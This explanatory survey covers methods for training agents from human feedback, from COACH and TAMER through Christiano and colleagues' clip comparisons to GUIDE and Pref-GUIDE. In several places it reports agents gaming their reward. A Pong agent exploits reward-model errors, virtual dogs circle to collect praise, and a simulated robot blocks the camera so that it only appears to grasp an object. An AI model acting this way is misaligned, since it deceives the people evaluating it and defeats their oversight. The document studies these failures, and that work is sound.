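Suppose an agent can take three actions, with values of 1, 2 and 3. If it always takes the worst one, V is 1, and the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. If it always takes the best one, V is 3, and the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1. The judgement of the middle action changes from approval to disapproval, even though its value is still 2.

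| What the agent usually does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each action equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column also shows why a trainer might praise less as the agent improves. The best action has an advantage of 2 when the agent never takes it and 0 when the agent always does, so a trainer whose feedback matches the advantage would eventually stop praising it.

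Trainers do behave roughly like this. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants who taught a single dog gave less praise for correct steps as the dog improved. After seven days of perfect behaviour, the praise for each intermediate step was still about 0.4 on a scale where 1 was the maximum, but the total reward for the loop through the garden was no longer clearly positive. Researchers had seen a similar decline with Cobot, a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room from the rewards its users gave it. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) recounts that people gave more positive than negative reward and stopped giving positive reward once an agent appeared to have learned the task. An agent that treats approval as reward would therefore receive less and less reward for its best behaviour.

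Tired trainers would also give less feedback, so a decline alone does not prove that people are judging advantage. The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is better evidence because fatigue is unlikely to turn approval into disapproval. But the ratings fit the advantage formula only loosely. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual detour should get a rating of 0, and a dog that switches from the best route to the detour should get the lowest rating. The dog that had always taken the detour got the lowest average instead, although its ratings did not differ reliably from those of the dog that had switched. Trainers may have grown impatient because they expected it to improve. The experiment shows that trainers judge an agent relative to its earlier behavior, but not that their ratings measure advantage.

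### How COACH uses the signal

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the assumption that feedback does approximate the advantage. Its name, COACH, stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic learns what reward to expect and calculates how much better or worse each step turned out, which on average equals the advantage. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic, and the agent uses the signal to change its policy directly:

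θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, f is the trainer's feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the update from favoring common actions merely because the agent takes them more often and so receives more feedback on them.

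A robot with two actions and one adjustable number, θ, illustrates the arithmetic. It moves forward with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. For this policy, ∇π/π for moving forward equals one minus that probability, so it is also 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, one "good" (+1) after the robot moves forward raises θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the probability to 0.56. One "bad" (−1) instead would lower the probability to 0.44. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

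MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Feedback from a real trainer who praises every step onto the path, forward or backward, does not meet this condition.

### Late signals and long memories

The robot in their tests made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the trainer's signal always came too late. COACH assumes a fixed delay and applies the signal to what the robot was doing six decisions earlier, about 0.2 seconds. It also lets the signal affect still earlier actions by means of an eligibility trace, a running record of recent behaviour:

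e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The agent then changes θ by α · f · e. At each step, it multiplies its record of earlier actions by λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, an action loses half its weight after about 14 decisions, or less than half a second. With λ = 0.9999, losing half takes nearly four minutes.

The trainer could choose between these two memories by pressing different buttons. The +1 and −1 buttons used the short one and mostly affected actions from the last second or so. The +4 button used the long one, so a single press could reward a whole sequence of actions. With that button, an action from a minute before still received 83% of the full credit.

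### Five behaviours on a robot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way or stand still. Its trainer gave feedback with a video game controller and could not see how the robot processed its camera images. The tasks involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. MacGlashan and colleagues designed image features that picked out these colours, so the robot did not have to learn from raw pixels.

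The trainer taught COACH five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking the result:

- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near,
- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far,
- follow the ball,
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder,
- drive to the cylinder.

TAMER also learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball, but failed on the other two, which the trainer taught in parts. To teach the robot to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. While TAMER was learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer lured it there with the ball, as an animal trainer might, then pressed +4 to reward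 everything it had done on the way. TAMER spreads a signal over less than a second of behaviour, so it could not learn from this.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER interprets a signal. They taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large number. They also taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then approved once, and the robot moved forward.

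Suppose, for example, that earlier presses taught TAMER to predict an approval of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. A single press for staying still then counts as only 1, so TAMER lowers its prediction of 4. If that prediction falls below 2, the robot moves forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely, so a trainer can give weaker praise for behaviour the agent has mastered without undoing it.

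The comparison is limited, however. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately gave larger rewards for larger improvements and less praise as the robot learned, which is the kind of feedback COACH is designed to handle. Lure training also requires a long memory, which TAMER lacks by design. The study shows what an expert can do with COACH in two minutes, but not whether a non-expert could do the same.

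*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that works from images. Deep COACH learned two tasks in Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room, each in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Like Deep TAMER, it used a pretrained encoder and learned repeatedly from stored feedback. The researchers also pushed the policy to keep its action probabilities fairly even, so that a few signals could change its behavior. Without this, the original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change it.

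Two of the authors did the training, and they gave less feedback as the agent improved. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block but needed many signals before its behaviour changed, and on the patrol task it sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts to later work.

### Signals as right-or-wrong labels

A different way to avoid reward loops is to treat each signal as a label that marks the action as right or wrong. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed this approach for agents that also receive reward from the task. They assume that a label is correct with probability C. If the trainer has labelled an action several times, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get the net approval, Δ. The probability that the action is right is then

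C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and three net approvals, the numerator is 0.8³ = 0.512. The other term in the denominator is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the probability is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%. One net approval would give 80%. If the trainer were right 55% of the time, three net approvals would give about 65%. If C were 0.5, the labels would make no difference.

The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates from the task's reward. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent's experience so far gives the approved one only a 30% chance of being best. The products are 0.3 × 0.985 for that action and 0.7 × 0.015 for the other, which makes the approved action about 96% likely to be best. As the agent gains experience, its own estimates become more certain and can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

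Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise learned faster than three methods that turned labels into numerical rewards. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise was still the best in Frogger but not in Pac-Man. Adding the labels to the game's reward again caused loops, with Pac-Man moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost approached.

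The formula assumes that each label is independent evidence. If a trainer wrongly believes a move is good, they will probably approve of it every time, so three approvals provide little more evidence than one. The calculated 98% would then be far too high.

Advise also conflicts with what MacGlashan and colleagues found. If a trainer approves of a detour when the dog is performing badly and objects to it once the dog has improved, the two labels cancel out and the agent is back at 50%, as if the trainer had never commented. COACH would have made the detour more likely while it was an improvement and less likely afterwards. However, Advise keeps its count when the trainer stops praising and uses the task's reward to improve further, whereas COACH depends on the trainer to object to behaviour that is no longer good enough.

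Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with people by asking 26 volunteers from a university campus to label recorded Pac-Man moves as correct or bad. Agents then used those labels while practising for 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without labels, 444 with labels from a simulated teacher and 462 with labels from the volunteers. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413, in the same order.

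The volunteers probably did better because they recognised several ways of winning. The simulated teacher judged moves against only one, so it labelled good moves as bad if they were not part of it. This is encouraging for teaching by non-experts, but the conditions helped the volunteers. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to judge it, and they had all played the game beforehand.

### What silence means

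The volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the moves. TAMER and the original form of Advise learn nothing from unlabeled moves. But silence can be informative if trainers tend to comment more on right actions than wrong ones, or the reverse. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) found that trainers use a variety of strategies and that some of them use silence to mean "right" or "wrong".

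For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before the trainer responds. If the trainer praises 90% of correct actions and says nothing about 90% of wrong ones, silence makes the action 90% likely to be wrong. If the trainer instead objects to 90% of wrong actions and says nothing about 90% of correct ones, silence makes it 90% likely to be right. If the trainer comments on both kinds of action equally often, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

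Loftin and colleagues developed two algorithms that take this into account, one of which works out the trainer's strategy during training. In their user studies, both learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The task in those studies was simple, and an action had no effect on what came next. They obtained similar results for sequences of actions, but with simulated trainers.

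Telling people what their silence will mean is not a reliable solution. When Cederborg and colleagues told volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the quality of their labels fell to about that of the simulated teacher's. Telling them that silence would count as disapproval made little difference. The agents did best when they treated silence as approval, even if the volunteers had been told the opposite.

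That result may be due as much to the videos as to the volunteers. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so most moves were better than random. Agents that treated every recorded move as good, without using any human labels, did better than agents that treated every move as bad. In recordings of a beginner's play, most of the unlabelled moves might be mistakes, and an agent that treated silence as approval would learn them.

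## Contractors who compared short video clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks with at most about five hours of human work per task. They paid contractors to compare pairs of short video clips of the agent and trained a reward model on the answers. Each Atari agent played for about 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours at the speed of the clips. The clips the contractors compared covered about 0.5% of that playing time.

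### How a reward model stands in for a person

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
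3. The reward model, a neural network, trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent starts using the updated version.

The agent keeps practising while the labeller watches a clip or takes a break. Because the labeller judges recordings, the system, unlike TAMER and COACH, doesn't have to correct for reaction time.

Christiano and colleagues took care that the agents learned about the task only from people. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the end of each game, because an agent could learn something about its goal from when it died. In the simulated robot tasks, they removed a penalty for using too much force at the joints, since a person watching a video cannot see force.

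### Turning choices into rewards

A comparison shows which clip a person preferred, but the agent needs a number for every moment. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for each clip, added up over all its time steps. If they are 2 and 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

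People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The allowance for random answers keeps the predicted probability of either choice between 5% and 95%. Training penalises the reward model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the labeller picks the worse clip by accident, the penalty is about 3 with the allowance and about 10 without it, so one slip distorts the model much less. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers.

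The model learns which parts of a clip matter from many comparisons, because a single comparison doesn't show which part the person liked. If people keep preferring clips in which the player's ship shoots an enemy, whatever else happens in them, the model can reduce its penalty by predicting a high reward for those moments.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another and, over many labels, roughly by how much, but not whether either is good.

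### What people judge when they compare

The formula is accurate only if people tend to prefer the clip that contains more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which they probably would not. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. If the scrape subtracts one point and nothing else counts, the totals are 0 and −1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the clip of the car about to crash.

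Researchers can instead assume that people judge by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Regret is the negative of the advantage, calculated for an agent that otherwise behaves perfectly. The car that escapes has the lower regret, and regret predicted people's choices better in the study's data. This is consistent with the virtual dog experiments, in which people also commented on the quality of each decision. How a movement looks can also affect people's choices. In a robot experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. For some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

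Training can also bring people's judgements closer to the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring of a small delivery game, then trained some to compare paths by total reward and others by regret. Each group's choices fitted its intended measure better than the choices of people without this training. Learning from the regret group's choices produced near-optimal agents more often, but learning from the total-reward group's choices gave comparatively poor results. The training no longer helped when participants had to apply regret to an unfamiliar game, perhaps because they were tired.

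The contractors in 2017 received a milder form of such guidance. They were instructed to judge only the events in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Like the formula, this would favour the car that has not hit the wall yet.

### Who taught what

The contractors were not experts in machine learning. They knew nothing about the learning algorithm and were unfamiliar with the robot tasks, but they did not have to work out the goal for themselves. Those who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. The instructions then described good behaviour in a sentence or two. In Pong, for example, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent and bad to let it past one's own paddle.

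| Behaviour | Who compared the clips | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robot tasks | Contractors | 700 each |
| Two simulated robot tasks (Reacher and Cheetah) | One of the researchers | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | The researchers | 900 |
| Running on one leg | The researchers | 800 |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | The researchers | About 1,300 |

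To measure the quality of the human labels, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on perfect labels, which a program calculated from the task's true reward. In the robot tasks, agents needed between one and two times as many human labels as perfect ones to perform equally well. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents that learned directly from the true reward.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better than perfect ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

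In the Atari games, human labels usually worked as well as the same number of perfect labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer perfect labels. Where they fell short, this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other or worked in bursts, which would concentrate the labels on a few stages of the agent's learning. Human labels worked better than expected in Enduro. An agent that learns from the score there must first overtake a car by luck, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward overtaking. As in TAMER, people helped most where they could see the agent's progress before the score changed.

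These comparisons are less certain than they look, because each human-trained result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

The backflip became the best-known result. According to the research paper, the team itself gave the feedback for it and for the other new behaviours. These researchers knew how the system worked and had chosen the goal. People often credit the backflip to a non-expert. The confusion goes back to the announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), which gives backflips as an example of what a non-expert can teach with as little as 30 minutes of feedback.

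Non-experts did later teach the same one-legged robot to do a backflip. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed examples of good and bad behaviour to six people with no knowledge of the simulated robots. Each person then spent 30 minutes comparing clips and 30 minutes rating them. The best agent from each method learned to flip, but White and colleagues do not report how many of the six people succeeded.

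A backflip is easier to judge than to define. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from under an hour of comparisons. The agent practised for about 70 simulated hours during those comparisons.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a robot task required less than an hour of their time and an Atari game required about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours at the US minimum wage cost about $36. A day of computing for the same agent cost about $25. At that wage, paying someone to watch all 900 hours of play would have cost more than $6,500.

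They concluded that further savings on labels would soon stop mattering much. Halving the number of comparisons would save $18 of the $61 total. The estimate covers only the time spent answering, not recruiting contractors, writing their instructions or repeating failed runs, and it applies to tasks that a person can judge in a few seconds.

### Where the method failed

When trained on human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With perfect labels, it eventually did almost as well as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the human judgements were at least part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing. If so, more comparisons of the same kind might not have helped.

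Agents also failed when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The labels in this test were perfect, so human error was not the cause. The reward model had been trained only on beginner play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover, where the model could predict too much reward. The agent then learned to seek out those situations, which is called reward hacking. The virtual dogs that circled for praise behaved similarly, but here the error was in the reward model.

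Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. They asked for many at the start, when the reward model was least accurate, and gradually fewer later. Someone who sees a pointless rally can then mark it down, if a clip of under two seconds is long enough to show that it is pointless.

Fresh labels do not help if the labeller cannot see the mistake. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly learned what people approved of. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

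### Choosing which clips to ask about

If people judge only a small part of the agent's behaviour, choosing that part well should help. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels and averaged their predictions. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most, since a person's answer about such a pair should be more informative than an answer all three models already predict.

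In some tasks, this selection worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by how useful the answer was likely to be. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot does something similar by calculating which pair should reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most, on average. But in tests with simulated teachers, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *LEMUR* that picking uncertain pairs brought only a modest gain, and they kept to random ones.

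The most uncertain pairs may also be the hardest for people to judge. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that barely moves. The models may disagree about such a clip, but a person sees little to judge and may answer wrongly. SENIOR instead selects clips in which the arm moves clearly, and pairs clips that show it moving in different directions. Adding SENIOR to an existing algorithm raised its average success rate on six simulated tasks from 54% to 97%. However, SENIOR also changes how the agent explores, and a program supplied the labels, so the result does not show that people find these pairs easier to judge.

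Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time rose in proportion to clip length.

Another option is to show more than two clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user study in which participants who compared groups of clips produced 86.7% more comparisons in the same time, with fewer errors. The participants were experts, so non-experts might find it harder to keep track of a whole group.

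### Comparing or rating

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores. Their experiment comparing the two used perfect labels, so it tested only which kind of label a reward model learns from more easily. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where total rewards varied widely in size. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

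Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested people directly on simpler tasks in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, running seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others chose the larger of two. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the results. Asking for comparisons directly produced fewer errors in all seven experiments and took less time. The difference in errors was large for distances (17% against 46%) but small for judging advertising slogans (29% against 31%). A number can carry more information than a choice, though, so comparisons are preferable only if they are accurate enough to make up for the lost information.

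In the user study by White and colleagues, however, 20 people rated clips of an agent faster than they compared them. They spent 30 minutes on each task, in random order, and gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On the whole, they found comparing more demanding and discouraging. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

This result is narrower than it appears. Participants could rate a clip only as good or bad, so a rating carried at most one bit, just like a choice between two clips. Each comparison also required watching two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (14). Results differed a good deal between participants. One person's ratings produced a Cheetah agent that ended with a score below −10, while most other agents passed 20.

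When one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight levels, agents learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people chose their own number of levels, using between 4 and 12. People also gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, and some levels received only one clip.

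Kharyal and colleagues designed their algorithm, R4, for such uneven ratings. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is the average of the squared differences, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. R4 uses only the order of the levels, so it does not matter whether one person's "4" is as good as another's.

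R4 produced better agents than the method of White and colleagues did from the same human ratings. In the hopping task, R4's agents scored about 1,410 on average, compared with 724 for the other method. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that rating was easy for them. But nobody in the study compared clips, so the study does not show that rating is easier than comparing. Seven of the eight participants also had a background in computing or AI. R4 matched or beat comparison-based methods in six other tasks, but with simulated feedback.

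This reliance on simulated teachers is common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves. A simulated teacher that always has access to the true reward can compare and rate equally well, so such tests provide little evidence about whether comparing or rating is easier for a person.

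Whether ratings or comparisons work better may depend on how much the agent has learned. Early on, ratings can show that everything the agent does is bad, which comparisons cannot. Later, when nearly every clip is good, another "good" rating adds almost nothing, while a comparison can still separate a good clip from a slightly better one. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and using comparisons for refinement. The two may be hard to combine, however. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that people's ratings and comparisons of the same language-model answers disagreed in 58% of cases, including those where only one of the two judgements was a tie.

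### From video clips to language models

The method of Christiano and colleagues became the usual way to train language models from human feedback. Labellers read two answers to the same request instead of watching two clips, and the reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula again turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on comparisons as common practice. Labellers can often say whether an answer is much better or only slightly better, but developers may keep only which answer was preferred when they train the reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most of this training treats an answer as a single step, so it makes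 little difference whether people judge by total reward or by regret.

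## Fifty trainers giving live feedback: GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

A contractor who compares recordings cannot correct an agent while it acts. Zhang and colleagues returned to live training with GUIDE, a system from Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid them $20 per session. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) calls this by far the largest study of its kind. However, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) had already described 561 museum visitors training the video game character Mario. Fifty trainers is still unusually many. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn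 from people, and ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

### Ten minutes with a mouse

Each person trained agents in three games. In Bowling, the agent rolls a ball ten times and scores a point for every pin it hits. In Find Treasure, it searches a maze but sees only the parts it has already explored. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases an opponent through a maze, and the opponent runs away according to fixed rules. In both maze games, the agent gets 10 points for finding the treasure or catching the opponent, loses 1 point at every step, and has 15 seconds to succeed.

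Training lasted 5 minutes for Bowling and 10 minutes for each maze game. Instead of pressing keys, trainers held the mouse over a scale from −1 to 1 and moved it as their opinion changed. The data contain about two ratings a second, or roughly 1,200 in ten minutes. GUIDE assumed that every rating came 2 seconds late in Bowling and 1 second late in the mazes. It added the rating to the game's own reward for the step in question:

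r = r_human + r_game

Unlike TAMER, GUIDE adds up future rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The virtual dogs that circled for praise also added up future rewards. The maze games offer some protection against such circling, because full approval is worth 1 point and only cancels the point lost at each step. An agent that wanders collecting praise can at best break even, while one that reaches the treasure earns 10 points.

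During training, a neural network learned to predict the trainer's ratings. The agent could then continue to learn from these predictions after the trainer had left.

On average, agents trained by the 50 participants did much better in both mazes than agents that used the same algorithm but learned only from the game's reward. Guidance raised success rates by up to 30%, and guided agents reached the level of unguided ones in half the time. In Bowling, guidance made little difference. This version of Bowling is simpler than the Atari game that Deep TAMER learned, since the agent makes only three choices per roll and gets its score immediately.

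GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the mazes. But the GUIDE agents received the game's reward as well as the trainer's feedback, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the trainer, so this result does not show that moving a mouse works better than pressing keys.

### Who trained well

Before training, the participants took six short cognitive tests. They had to line up two objects by eye, react to a change of colour, predict where a moving ball would go, rotate shapes in their heads, find the piece that fitted another, and recognise a maze from a video of an agent moving through it.

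People with higher scores tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), and the two tests with shapes were the best predictors. The strength of the link is unclear, because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and the maximum possible is 1. If the calculation included all 50 people, a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45. Test scores would then account for about a fifth of the variation in agents' performance.

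People with faster reactions trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek. GUIDE's fixed delay may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues chose the delay by trying the system themselves, so GUIDE would match a slower person's ratings to the wrong moments.

In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) gave the same tests to 50 people who trained agents with the updated Deep TAMER. Higher overall scores again went with better agents, but the link was statistically strong only in Find Treasure, and the researchers drew no general conclusion. Duke's article goes further, stating that abilities such as spatial reasoning "significantly influenced" how well people could guide an AI. A correlation cannot show this because, for example, people who were concentrating hard that day may have done better at both the tests and the training.

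### Similar behaviour, different ratings

Boyuan Chen, who directs the Duke laboratory, argues in the same article that judging whether someone is getting better at a task is not that hard. In the virtual dog experiments, however, people judged a dog's ability well but its daily improvement poorly. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), both paid online workers and computer science students who worked with a text classifier over several rounds thought it had become more accurate when it had not.

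In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers. They used an image-recognition network to find moments of play that looked alike but were at least 100 time steps apart. The same trainer could rate such moments very differently, and most trainers did not reliably give them similar ratings, although this was less obvious in Bowling.

Ji and Chen attribute this inconsistency to trainers expecting more over time. A trainer may approve of exploring at first, then object to it once they think the agent should head for the treasure. This fits the earlier finding that people judge a step against what the agent usually does. However, bored or careless trainers would also rate similar moments differently, so the inconsistency alone does not prove that standards rose.

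In the museum study, Li and colleagues saw trainers change the goal. Once Mario could run to the right and finish the level, people began to teach other behaviors, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Scores fell, partly because the agents had to unlearn running to the right.

Some changes in people's judgements may be worth keeping. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people who judged repeated moral scenarios in at least three sessions. They were less consistent on cases they found difficult, and models of their preferences differed more when the sessions were further apart. If a trainer has reconsidered a judgement, a method that treats the change as noise will discard the better judgement along with the worse one.

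### Forty-five comparisons from ten ratings

Pref-GUIDE assumes that a trainer's standard stays about the same for five seconds, which covers ten consecutive ratings. It compares every pair of those ratings, giving 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.1, so a rating of 0.50 beats 0.20 but ties with 0.46. A reward model then learns from the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, as with the contractors' choices.

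Suppose a trainer always prefers exploring to standing still but becomes stricter over time. The agent mostly stands still at first and mostly explores later. Two windows of ten ratings might look like this:

| | Standing still | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds near the start | Nine ratings of +0.1 | One rating of +0.6 |
| Five seconds near the end | One rating of −0.6 | Nine ratings of −0.1 |
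| Average | +0.03 | −0.03 |

A model that learns the average rating for each behaviour would score standing still slightly higher than exploring. But within each window, exploring is rated higher in all nine comparisons with standing still, and the other 36 comparisons are ties. Pref-GUIDE therefore gets 18 comparisons from the two windows that favour exploring and none that favour standing still.

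If the window moves forward one rating at a time, ten minutes of feedback yields about 10,800 different pairs. That is nearly twice as many comparisons as the contractors made for each Atari game in 2017, but they come from only 1,200 ratings. One careless rating can affect up to 18 comparisons.

Ji and Chen tested both rules by removing them one at a time. Agents did worse without the five-second window, which supports the idea that ratings are easier to compare when they are given close together. They also did worse without the allowance for ties.

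### Fifty models vote

Some trainers give more useful ratings than others. Pref-GUIDE therefore trains a separate reward model for each trainer and uses all 50 models to compare each pair of clips. If 35 models predict a higher reward for the first clip and 15 for the second, the first clip gets a label of about 0.7 instead of a plain win. A final reward model learns from these labels and guides the agent after the trainer has left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in each maze game.

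Ji and Chen report results for all 50 trainers and for a "top 15", the people with the highest cognitive test scores, who did not necessarily train the best agents. In the top 15, reward models built from one person's comparisons did better than GUIDE's rating model in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, these models did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best in both groups, with similar results for each. All 50 models appear to have voted in both cases, which may explain the similarity, because the agents of the top 15 would also have benefited from the other 35 people's feedback.

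The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the trainers, and their models cast 29% to 30% of the votes on the winning side. Ji and Chen interpret this as balanced influence. But 50 models voting at random would produce the same shares, so the result does not show that low scorers judged as well as the others.

In both mazes, voting beat a reward function designed by experts, which rewarded the agent for exploring until it could see its target and then for getting closer. Zhang and colleagues had described this function as an upper limit for GUIDE. The result shows that the function could be improved on, but not that one untrained person can do better than an expert, because the votes drew on more than eight hours of human feedback for each maze game.

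Voting works best when people make different mistakes. Suppose each of the 50 models is right about a pair of clips 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. More than half of the models will then be right about 90% of the time. But if a clip is misleading and each model is right only 40% of the time, more than half will be right only about 6% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies errors that most people share. If 50 people had watched the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, most of them would probably have approved.

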